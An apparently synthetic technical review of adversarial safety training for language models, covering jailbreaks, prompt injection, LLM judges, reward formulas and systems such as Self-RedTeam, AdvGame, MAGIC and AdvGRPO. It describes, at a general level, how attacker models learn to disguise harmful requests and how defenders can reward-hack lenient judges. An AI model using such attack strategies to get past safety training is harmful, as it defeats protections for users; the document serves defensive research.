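# Training language models against a learned attacker, and using the attack score as the defender's reward

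## Attackers, defenders and judges: the background

Companies that release language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon or committing fraud. This training usually works when someone asks plainly, but it works less well when someone presents the request as fiction or spreads it over several messages. A prompt that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they train the model to withstand jailbreaks. They can take the jailbreaks from an existing collection or have a second model write them and keep learning as the first one improves.

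Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling any AI reading it to persuade the user to exercise daily. If the summary includes advice to exercise, the injection has worked. The advice is harmless, but the assistant has followed a stranger's text instead of its user. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at OpenAI to plant instructions of this kind, with daily exercise among the goals. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, objects to people saying "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. He defines an injection as requiring trusted and untrusted text joined in one prompt, while a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training. Usage has not settled. The taxonomy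 in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), as the OECD summarises it, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection, and a direct injection typed in by the user can be hard to tell from a jailbreak.

Experiments on either kind of attack have the same three parts. The attacker is a model or procedure that writes prompts. The defender is the model that answers them, which developers want to make safer. The judge reads the answer and rates how far the attack succeeded. It is usually another language model, because people are too slow and expensive to rate as many exchanges as training needs. In the exercise example, the judge is asked whether the text urges daily exercise, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes".

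The attacker usually starts from a seed prompt, which is a plain request, and rewrites it. Some seeds are deliberately harmless, because otherwise a defender could earn a perfect safety record by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request about a program that reads public government files. An attacker can rephrase this request until it sounds sinister, and if the defender then declines, that is an over-refusal. The attacker could also exploit the set-up by replacing the request with an easier one, so most set-ups add a faithfulness check, which tests whether the rewritten prompt still makes the same request as the seed.

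The usual summary number is the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a behaviour $y$ and attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the defender's reply and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. The formula leaves a good deal open. Some researchers count attack prompts, others count harmful requests and call a request broken if any of several attempts gets through. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, report both for the same undefended model under the same multi-turn attack: 50.7% of the prompts succeeded, and 94.9% of the requests fell to at least one of ten strategies. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, under older scoring methods that searched replies for set phrases, the length at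 which the experimenter cut off the reply could move the ASR by up to 30%. So an ASR from one paper is seldom comparable with an ASR from another.

### Harm, score and reward

A phrase like "the attack succeeded" can refer to three different quantities, and much of the dispute about adversarial training comes from treating them as one. Harm is the real-world damage that results if somebody uses the reply. The score is the judge's rating of the reply. The reward is the number the training algorithm receives, which the designer computes from the score by some rule.

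The attack success rate (ASR) can differ from the share of replies that could cause harm, even when the judge works as its designers intended. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply to a request for malicious software as a success if the defender clearly tried, whether or not the code runs. This is reasonable, because they want to measure the defender's willingness separately from its skill. But an ASR of 30% on this standard does not mean that 30% of the replies could hurt anyone. Judges also make mistakes, and if one misses a harmful reply during training, the defender receives the same full reward as it would for a safe reply.

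*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of turning an attack score into a reward. A judge gives each reply to a harmful request an attack score $A$ between 0 and 1. The attacker receives $A$ as part of its reward, and the defender receives $1 - A$. On harmless requests, the defender receives a helpfulness score instead. Hand-written rules override these rewards in some cases. For example, if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the defender's reply come from a non-Latin alphabet, the defender's reward drops to zero regardless of the judge's score. The designers added this rule because switching languages can easily confuse a judge, so that its score no longer reflects how harmful the reply is.

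A reward can also penalise a harmless reply. Liu and colleagues use a judge that labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. If the defender answers a harmful request with safe information instead of refusing, it gains points for doing no harm and loses points for not refusing. If the two amounts are equal, this part of the reward is zero, though many people would think the reply was the best one available.

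What the reward does to the model depends on the training method. In reinforcement learning the model writes several replies, each gets a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that replies with high rewards become more probable. GRPO, a version that several of the newer systems use, compares each reply only with the others in its group:

$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

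Four replies with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. If a judge is too lenient by the same amount on every reply to a prompt, the error does no damage because it cancels when the mean reward is subtracted, but leniency towards one style of reply pushes the defender towards that style. This uneven leniency is enough for reward hacking, in which a model raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

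In preference training, a judge sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the algorithm raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends on the difference between their hidden rewards, which do not have to be specified. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) prefer comparisons to scores for single replies, because there is no ground truth to check a score against and a judge may not use its scale consistently from one context to the next. Comparing replies is easier for the judge, but any consistent bias the judge has will still affect the comparisons.

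Both methods normally include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The algorithm maximises

$$R - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the starting model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Paulus and colleagues chose, a reply that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start costs about 0.23 points of reward. The penalty keeps the model writing readable text and makes it expensive to pile all the probability on one trick.

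### Two training goals

A developer with a fixed attack suite, meaning a set of attack prompts that does not change during training, can aim for the lowest average loss over it. Loss is a number that is high when the defender answers badly, whether by helping with something harmful or by refusing something harmless. With $\theta$ for the defender's weights, the goal is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i).$$

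The other goal is the lowest loss against the worst attack that an attacker can find. For each seed prompt $s_j$ there is a set $S(s_j)$ of permitted rewrites, and the developer wants

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ \max_{x \in S(s_j)} L(\theta, x).$$

This is a minimax objective, in which the attack is the inner maximization and training is the outer minimization. If a seed has a thousand permitted rewrites and the defender falls for exactly one, with a loss of 1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, its average loss over the rewrites is 0.001. Its worst-case loss is 1, the same as if it fell for all thousand. The average is a fair guide to the risk from users who stumble on odd phrasings by accident, but the worst case better describes the risk from someone who can try again after every refusal and will eventually find the rewrite that works.

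The minimax goal promises more, but only for attacks inside $S$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who brought the formula into the training of neural networks for images, are explicit that a small worst-case loss is a guarantee against the permitted attacks and no others. Somebody also has to find the maximum. With language models nobody computes it; an attacker model stands in for it, and the defender trains on whatever that attacker happens to write. Liu and colleagues accordingly state the goal as a game between two models,

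$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big],$$

in which the attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes a reply $y_D$, and $r$ is a judge's rating that is high for safe replies. The expectation runs over prompts that the attacker actually produces. An attack that it never writes adds nothing to the defender's training, however dangerous the attack may be.

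### Early history

Mądry and colleagues worked on a simpler problem than jailbreaks. An image classifier will often mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. For each training image, they adjusted the pixels in small steps to raise the network's loss, while keeping the picture within a set distance of the original. They then trained the network on the altered images. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy, and their network for small colour photographs stayed at 46%.

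They had some evidence that the search was coming close to the true maximum. Restarting it from 100,000 random points around a single image led to nearly the same loss each time, with no outliers, although they granted that isolated points with higher loss might exist. This kind of search is much harder to set up for text. A limit on how much each pixel may change is easy to write down, but the permitted rewrites of a request are all the texts that still make the same request, and nobody can list those. Words also can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can.

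Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, replaced the pixel search with a language model. One model wrote questions, a chatbot of 280 billion parameters answered, and a classifier rated the answers for offensiveness. Half a million questions from an attacker without special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Training the attacker with the classifier's rating as its reward raised the rate above 40%. It also made the questions repetitive. In that run, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The run included a drift penalty, but at the weakest setting tested. The chatbot was not updated, since the aim was to find failures. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks written by people, a clear example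 of material for a fixed suite.

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker and a defender against each other over several rounds. Both started as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter model, with about 2,400 hand-written prompts, 1,700 of them for training. In each round the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and the defender answered them. Reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings) then sorted the exchanges. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that were both safe and helpful became training data for the defender. After four rounds, the defender's violation rate on adversarial test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, and it was still about as helpful on ordinary prompts. However, because reward models selected the training examples for both sides, their errors also affected the training.

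### Between a fixed suite and a moving opponent

Approaches range from fixed attack suites to co-training, in which attacker and defender both learn. They differ in how much the attacks adapt to the defender as it changes.

In the simplest form of adversarial training, the attack prompts never change. A more adaptive form runs a new search for each prompt against the current defender, as Mądry and colleagues did for images. This is slow for text. Mazeika and colleagues reported that one search, using a method that alters a prompt piece by piece, takes 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. Their training run had 500 steps of eight attack prompts each, so full searches would have taken about 1,300 processor-hours. They instead kept a pool of 180 prompts and slightly improved eight of them at every step, and the whole run took 16 hours on eight processors.

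A frozen attacker is a model that writes new prompts throughout training but does not learn. It takes little compute to run and its prompts vary, but they keep following the same patterns, which a defender can learn. Retraining the attacker in rounds, as Ge and colleagues did, is meant to prevent that. Strictly, their method is a form of co-training with very few turns. In *MAGIC* and in AdvGRPO, the system of Bullwinkel and colleagues, attacker and defender take turns in much shorter blocks. In AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, both models change at every step for up to 1,000 steps. Self-RedTeam, from Liu and colleagues, uses self-play, with one set of weights in both roles.

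Papers across this range use the word "static" for different things. Liu and colleagues apply it to an attack dataset, to an attacker and to a defender. Wen and colleagues call training signals static when the defender sees plain harmful requests with no attack wrapped around them. Other papers use the word for tests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) measures static ASR with stored jailbreaks, in contrast to an attacker that is trained against the particular model and gets eight sessions of five attempts at each request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) contrasts five static families of injection with six adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defender under test. A defender can train on a static suite and face adaptive tests, or the reverse, so a reader needs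 to know which part "static" describes.

Labels for experimental arms also vary between papers, and "defender-only" has two different meanings in the table below. The last row comes from *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), which keeps the defender fixed to study how the attacker changes.

| Work | Label | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Defender-Only | Defender trains on a fixed attack suite |
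| Wen and colleagues | No-Game | Defender trains on plain harmful requests, with no attacker |
| Wen and colleagues | Defender-only | Defender trains on new prompts from a frozen attacker |
| Paulus and colleagues | Fixed attacker | Attacker learns the output format but not how to attack better |
| *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* | Frozen defender | Attacker learns, defender never changes |

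The choice of baseline determines what a comparison can show. If co-training the attacker and defender beats training the defender on plain requests, the gain could come from the attacker's learning or just from the defender having seen disguised requests. Training against a frozen attacker that already attacks well is a much harder baseline to beat, and comparing co-training with it comes closer to isolating the effect of letting the attacker learn.

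## How co-training works, step by step

A round of co-training starts with a harmful seed prompt, such as Liu and colleagues' example of a request for a program that deletes government files. The attacker receives the seed and an instruction to rewrite it, and might wrap the request in a story or a professional pretext. The defender then receives only the rewritten prompt, with no label marking the request as harmful, so it has to work that out from the text. The judge evaluates the defender's reply, and usually the rewrite as well. A formula turns the verdict into a reward for each side, and the training algorithm updates the weights.

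If the seed is harmless, the attacker usually tries to provoke an over-refusal instead. Training repeats these rounds for a few hundred steps, each with a batch of seeds.

The designer still has to decide whether the two roles share weights, when each side learns, and whether the game should be zero-sum, meaning that one side's loss is exactly the other side's gain.

### Self-RedTeam: one model against itself

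In Self-RedTeam a single model writes the attack under one instruction and answers it under another. The judge is WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, which supplies the yes-or-no labels for a harmful prompt, a harmful reply and a refusal. Liu and colleagues build the defender's reward from two main parts:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{harm}} & \text{reply safe} \\ -r_{\text{harm}} & \text{reply harmful} \end{cases}$$

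$$R_{\text{refusal}} = \begin{cases} +r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{harmful prompt refused, or harmless prompt answered} \\ -r_{\text{refusal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attacker receives the same two amounts with the signs reversed, so the full rewards are

$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{\text{format},D},$$
$$R_A = -R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{refusal}} + R_{\text{format},A} + R_{\text{revision}}.$$

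The format terms reward each role for keeping its reasoning separate from its public text. The revision term checks faithfulness by rewarding the attacker when the rewritten prompt falls into the same class as the seed, harmful or harmless. This test is loose, since a harmful request about deleting files could become a different harmful request and still pass.

Only the harm and refusal terms are zero-sum. Liu and colleagues interpret the other terms as limits on which strategies each side may use. Their proof about the game's equilibrium depends on this interpretation.

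The main attraction of using one model is that it requires fewer computing resources. There is no second model to store, and a run takes two to four hours on four high-end processors. Self-play took 44–48% longer than training the defender alone on fixed attacks, because the model also has to write the attacks.

Training one model in both roles is difficult because the same weights receive opposite rewards. Suppose a safe reply gives the defender +1 and the attacker −1, a harmful reply does the reverse, and the defender wins nine rounds in ten. If the algorithm pooled the rewards from both roles, their mean would be 0 and every failed attack would get an advantage of −1. Training would then mostly make the attacker's usual prompts less probable. Liu and colleagues instead normalise the rewards for each role separately. In this example the attacker's mean reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation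 is 0.6, so a failed attack gets an advantage of −0.33 and a successful one gets +3. Each rare success therefore has nine times the weight of a failure in the attacker's training. Liu and colleagues report that separate normalisation was critical to getting one model to learn both roles.

Both roles also write out their reasoning before their public text. This reasoning is hidden from the opponent and the judge so that each side can plan without revealing its plan. The benefit depended on the model. After self-play without hidden reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, complied with 52.8% of harmless prompts built to look like jailbreaks. With hidden reasoning, it complied with 85.2%. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, compliance was 94.8% without hidden reasoning and 95.5% with it.

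Two further measures keep the defender usable. Half of the prompts skip the attacker and reach the defender unchanged, so it also practises on plain requests. Liu and colleagues also mix in 30,000 ordinary examples of the model's own earlier answers, because the game reward doesn't measure answer quality. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a strong reference model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen won 36.9% of comparisons before training, 21.0% after self-play alone, and 38.1% after self-play with the extra examples.

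### AdvGame: two models and swapped goals

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights between the attacker and defender. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Opposite goals in one set of weights may also interfere with each other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. With two separate models, the attacker doesn't have to be safe. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues used a copy with its refusals removed as the attacker and trained the ordinary version as the defender.

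It is hard to tell how much using separate weights contributes, because the version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam differs from it in both weight sharing and reward structure.

In each round of AdvGame, the attacker produces two rewrites of each seed, and a faithfulness judge checks that each keeps the seed's meaning. The defender writes two replies to every rewrite that passes. The judge picks the better reply in each pair, then compares the two rewrites by their winning replies, so the attacker has to beat the better of the defender's two attempts.

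The judge applies one of two standards. Compliance means answering the request directly and helpfully. Deflection means engaging with the user while withholding what they asked for, for example by offering safe information on a neighbouring subject. Write $P_{\text{comply}}$ for the probability that the judge prefers one reply to another on compliance, and $P_{\text{deflect}}$ for the same probability on deflection. When the rewrites are faithful, the two sides' preferences are

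$$P_{\text{defender}} = \begin{cases} P_{\text{comply}} & \text{harmless seed} \\ P_{\text{deflect}} & \text{harmful seed} \end{cases}$$

$$P_{\text{attacker}} = \begin{cases} P_{\text{deflect}} & \text{harmless seed} \\ P_{\text{comply}} & \text{harmful seed} \end{cases}$$

A faithful rewrite always beats an unfaithful one. If both are unfaithful, the attacker learns nothing from that seed.

The attacker's reward swaps the defender's standards, so on a harmful seed the attacker needs a reply that complies, and on a harmless seed it needs one that deflects. Gibberish does neither, which removes the incentive to confuse the defender into producing it. Negating the defender's reward would have been simpler and made the game zero-sum, but it would have created that incentive. The judge's instructions for deflection put both unreadable text and a direct answer to the harmful request in the lowest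 band, 0 to 2 out of 10. An attacker that elicited gibberish would therefore do as well as one that obtained the harmful answer, and eliciting gibberish is probably easier. The defender would then get much of its practice against confusing prompts and little against disguised requests.

The argument seems sound for a judge that grades quality, but it applies less well to Self-RedTeam. If WildGuard labels a garbled reply to a harmless prompt as neither harmful nor a refusal, the defender gets full reward for it. The attacker gains nothing from this, but the defender can give useless replies without losing reward. Paulus and colleagues also ran no ablation (a run with one component removed or changed) that altered only the swap, so they inferred its benefit rather than measuring it.

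*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a newer system that trains one attacker alongside a varied set of defenders. The attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earn reward for both resisting the attack and finishing their original task. The rewards are again not exact opposites, because a defender that resists by abandoning its task meets only part of its goal.

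Because AdvGame's judge supplies winners and losers, Paulus and colleagues train both models with DPO. For a reply $y$ to an attack prompt $x$, let $g(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the factor by which the reply's probability has changed since training began. If $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ the losing one, the defender's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{g(y_w)}{g(y_l)}\right),$$

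where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start $g$ is 1 for every reply, so the fraction is 1 and the loss is about 0.693. If the winner becomes twice as probable and the loser half as probable, the fraction is 4, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. The attacker's loss has the same form, with rewrites in place of replies.

Both models change at every step, which could make training unstable. To reduce this risk, Paulus and colleagues generate prompts and replies with a running average of each model's weights instead of the newest weights. Removing the averaging raised the attack success rate on HarmBench's stored attacks from 4.7% to 19.9%. But in a version trained with GRPO, averaging raised the rate from 14.9% to 33.6%. DPO can learn from text that a slightly different model wrote, whereas GRPO seems to need text from the current model.

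### MAGIC: lessons before the game

Wen and colleagues also use two models, and also found that Llama-3.1-8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they taught the attacker from worked examples before the game began. They took 440 plain harmful requests from an existing benchmark, along with 8,800 rewrites of them in 20 styles, including role play, persuasion and translation. The benchmark contained only the requests and the finished rewrites, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the reasoning that might lead from one to the other. They added 20,000 harmless prompts with suspicious-looking rewrites, then trained the attacker to imitate all this material.

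The defender and attacker then take turns training. The defender trains for 15 steps while the attacker's weights stay fixed, then the attacker trains for 15 steps against a fixed defender, and so on. Both train with GRPO, which compares outputs from the model being trained in groups of four. In the defender's turn, the attacker writes one prompt per seed and the defender writes four replies to it. In the attacker's turn, the attacker writes four prompts from one seed and the defender answers each once.

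The reward formulas resemble those of Self-RedTeam:

$$R_D = R_{\text{harm}} + R_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad R_A = -R_D + R_{\text{format}}.$$

The harm part of the reward is worth plus or minus 1.0, and the other two parts are worth plus or minus 0.5 each. The judge, Qwen3Guard, has a middle category called "controversial", which Wen and colleagues count as harmful. They also set the drift penalty to zero, so the reward doesn't penalize either model for moving away from its starting point.

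MAGIC decides whether a refusal was right by the label of the original seed prompt, whereas Self-RedTeam uses the judge's label for the rewritten prompt. The seed's label comes with the dataset, so the attacker cannot change it by disguising the prompt. The attacker's instructions say to keep the seed's meaning, but MAGIC's reward has no term for faithfulness. If the attacker turns a harmless seed into a harmful request and the defender rightly refuses, the defender gets 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it would have received for answering the original request safely, and the attacker gains by the same amount.

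In MAGIC, only the attacker has to reason in a set format. When Wen and colleagues required this of the defender too, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 complied with 70.0% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 94.5% without the requirement. But Liu and colleagues found that hidden reasoning reduced over-refusal in Llama. The two studies used different models, judges and training data, so it seems better to test hidden reasoning for the defender on each model than to treat it as a general rule.

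When the attacker and defender take turns training, each learns against an opponent that stays fixed during its turn. Paulus and colleagues consider alternation inefficient and potentially unstable, so AdvGame updates both models together. The best evidence on how long turns should be comes from AdvGRPO, where Bullwinkel and colleagues compared switching every ten steps with switching every step, using three runs of each. On average, HarmBench attacks succeeded 4.9% of the time with ten-step turns and 6.0% with one-step turns. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

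### AdvGRPO: several rewards at once

AdvGRPO replaces yes-or-no labels with graded scores. Its judge, GPT-4.1, rates several qualities from 0 to 10, and a formula combines them into an attack score:

$$A = \frac{a\,(c + d)}{200}.$$

Here $a$ measures how fully the reply does what the seed asked, $c$ how harmful its content is, and $d$ how detailed it is. The defender's reward is $1 - A$ on harmful seeds. On harmless seeds it is a helpfulness score, $H = ad/100$, which leaves out harm and is high only when the reply is both relevant and detailed. Half of each defender batch consists of harmless requests, which reach the defender unchanged. Unlike the other three systems, AdvGRPO therefore does not train its defender on harmless requests that an attacker has made suspicious.

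Because the formula multiplies by $a$, a refusal with $a = 0$ has an attack score of 0 whatever its other ratings, and so does a harmful reply that has nothing to do with the request. A reply that is fully on topic ($a = 10$), entirely harmless ($c = 0$) and very detailed ($d = 10$) has an attack score of 0.5, so the defender loses half its reward for a reply with no harmful content.

The systems therefore have different standards for a good reply to a harmful request. The table applies their formulas and grading instructions to four kinds of reply. AdvGame uses its grades only to decide which of two replies wins, so readers can compare how the columns rank the replies, but not the sizes of the scores.

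| Reply to a harmful request | MAGIC, reward | AdvGame, deflection grade out of 10 | AdvGRPO, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 1.5 | 3 to 5 | About 1 |
| Safe information, no refusal | 0.5 | 8 to 10 | Between 0.5 and 1 |
| Full harmful answer | −1.5 | 0 to 2 | Near 0 |
| Unreadable text | 0.5, if labelled neither harmful nor a refusal | 0 to 2 | About 1 |

MAGIC's training encourages the defender to refuse outright, while AdvGame's encourages it to redirect the user. Comparing the two defenders by how often they refuse therefore partly measures this difference in training.

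The attacker in AdvGRPO has further rewards of its own. The attack score depends only on the defender's reply, so it tells the attacker little about what was wrong with a failed prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a prompt score,

$$P = \frac{f\,(s + h)}{200},$$

where $f$ is faithfulness to the seed, $s$ is how well the prompt follows the assigned type of attack, and $h$ is coherence. A prompt that abandons the seed gets almost nothing, however fluent it is. Attackers that reason before writing also receive

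$$T = \frac{m\,(n + \varphi)}{200}$$

for their reasoning, where $m$ is commitment to the task, $n$ conciseness and $\varphi$ faithfulness. The commitment factor deals with reasoning models that recognise the task as adversarial and talk themselves out of it. In the total, $A$ has weight 1 and $P$ and $T$ have weight 0.5 each.

AdvGRPO normalises each score within its group, takes the weighted sum of the results, and normalises again across the whole batch. If it added the raw scores instead, and $A$ ranged from 0 to 1 across a group while $P$ ranged only from 0.80 to 0.84, the differences in $P$ would barely affect the sum.

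Bullwinkel and colleagues can also train the attacker over several messages. The attacker receives each reply before writing its next prompt, for up to three turns, and the conversation stops early if the attack score passes 0.9. Each turn has its own attack score, so a good first message is rewarded even if the second fails. They used multi-turn training only to produce attackers. All the co-trained defenders they report were trained against single-message attacks, so their results don't test how multi-turn training affects a defender.

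### Four replies to one attack

Suppose the defender writes four replies to one attack, and the judge gives them attack scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. One reply was mostly harmful and three were mostly safe. With the reward $1 - A$, the defender's rewards are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.7, and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(-0.6)^2 + 3 \times (0.2)^2}{4}} = \sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.346.$$

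Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages.

| Reply | Attack score | Defender's reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.73 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.58 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.58 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.58 |

The update makes the harmful reply less probable and the three safe ones more probable, weighting the harmful reply three times as heavily as each safe one. The signs are reversed in the attacker's turn. If four different prompts had received these attack scores, the successful one would get +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, before accounting for the prompt score.

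MAGIC groups replies this way, with four answers to a single attack. AdvGRPO reruns the whole exchange for each member of a group, so its defender may answer four different rewrites of the same seed. A reply can then get a positive advantage simply because its attack was weak. When all the replies answer the same attack, differences in reward can only come from the replies and the judge's inconsistency.

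If all four attack scores are 0.1, every reward is 0.9, and the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are all 0. The formula would divide zero by zero, so AdvGRPO sets the advantages to 0. The group then contributes nothing to the update except through the drift penalty. The same happens if all four scores are 0.9, because the defender failed every time and has no better reply of its own to learn from.

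### Why a weak attacker stalls training

GRPO thus needs attacks that succeed some of the time. If an attack succeeds against each reply independently with probability $p$, and scores are all-or-nothing, the chance that a group of four contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 87.5%. At $p = 0.1$ it is about 34%, and at $p = 0.01$ it is about 4%. So when the attacker succeeds once in a hundred tries, about 96% of the groups on harmful seeds give the defender no training signal. The defender still learns from the harmless seeds, so it mostly learns to be helpful.

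Graded scores reduce this problem, since four safe replies will rarely get exactly the same score, but they also let a trivial difference between safe replies change the model as much as a real failure does. Attack scores of 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give rewards of 0.88, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. The advantages are again −1.73 and +0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When attacks rarely work, much of what the defender learns on harmful seeds may come from noise in the judge's scores or the judge's bias toward certain kinds of refusal.

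The other two systems avoid empty groups but still have the underlying problem. Self-RedTeam answers each prompt only once and normalises across the batch, so a batch still provides a signal if a few attacks succeed. AdvGame's judge must pick a winner even when both replies are safe, so the defender keeps learning which safe reply the judge prefers. This may improve the style of its replies more than its resistance to attack.

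Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this imbalance when they started both models from scratch. The defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker alone first, against a frozen GPT-4.1, and began co-training once the attacker could win. HarmBench attacks on the finished defender succeeded 4.9% of the time on average with this head start and 7.1% without it. On a second set of stored jailbreaks, from WildJailbreak, the rates were 21.8% and 32.1%, but the three runs without the head start varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 points) that they are too few to establish the size of the effect.

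MAGIC provides a partial counterexample. Wen and colleagues tried a version with a weaker attacker, the base model without the training in rewriting prompts. The resulting defender refused more harmful and harmless prompts than the defender from the full system. It complied with 8.0% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 19.8% for the full system, and answered 87.6% of the harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 96.8%. A stalled game does not always show up as a high attack success rate, and a developer who watched only that rate would have preferred the version with the weaker attacker.

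## What the equilibrium proofs guarantee

Self-RedTeam and MAGIC each include a theorem. Roughly, if training ends in an equilibrium between attacker and defender, the defender answers every prompt safely. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), a Self-RedTeam co-author, complained that current safety training offers no guarantees and described the game as "at least pointing us in the right direction to a provably safe model". The proofs are only a few lines long, and most of what needs checking is in their assumptions about the reward for each reply.

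### Self-RedTeam's theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In this game, the attacker's strategy is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy is a probability distribution over replies for each prompt.

Liu and colleagues rate each reply with a number $r$ between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply gets −1 and a safe one gets 0 or more. They assume that a plain refusal always gets exactly 0, because it is safe but useless. The attacker receives $-r$. Let $V$ be the defender's average reward at equilibrium. The proof then needs two steps, which Liu and colleagues arrange as an argument by contradiction:

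1. The defender could switch to refusing everything, which earns 0 against any attacker. At equilibrium no switch helps the defender, so $V \ge 0$.
2. The attacker could switch to sending one prompt $x$ every time. This doesn't help the attacker either, so the defender's average reward on $x$ is at least $V$.

Together they give, for every prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \ \ge\ V \ \ge\ 0.$$

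The second step extends the guarantee from the attacker's prompts to all prompts. If the defender failed on some prompt, the attacker would gain by sending that prompt, so the pair would not be in equilibrium.

The result bounds the defender's average score over its replies, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "safe" suggests. A defender that answers a prompt well half the time (+1) and harmfully half the time (−1) averages 0, so it meets the bound.

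A defender at equilibrium would not give harmful replies to prompts that the attacker actually sends, since dropping them would raise its reward. But suppose the attacker sends only a request for malicious software, to which the best available reply is a refusal worth 0. On some other prompt, the defender is equally likely to give a good reply worth +1 or a harmful one worth −1. The attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, where the average is also 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its reply to a prompt it never receives. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, yet anyone else who sends the second prompt has an even chance of getting a harmful reply.

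### MAGIC's guarantee for every reply

Wen and colleagues close this gap by using a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The attacker chooses its prompts knowing how the defender will respond.

The theorem assumes that every prompt has some fallback reply, such as a refusal, with a reward of at least zero. For any given prompt, let $M$ be the highest reward a reply can earn, so $M \ge 0$. If the defender gave even a small probability to a reply worth less than $M$, it could do better by moving that probability to the best reply. At equilibrium, then, every reply it might give earns exactly $M$, and so at least zero. The coin-tossing defender does not meet this condition.

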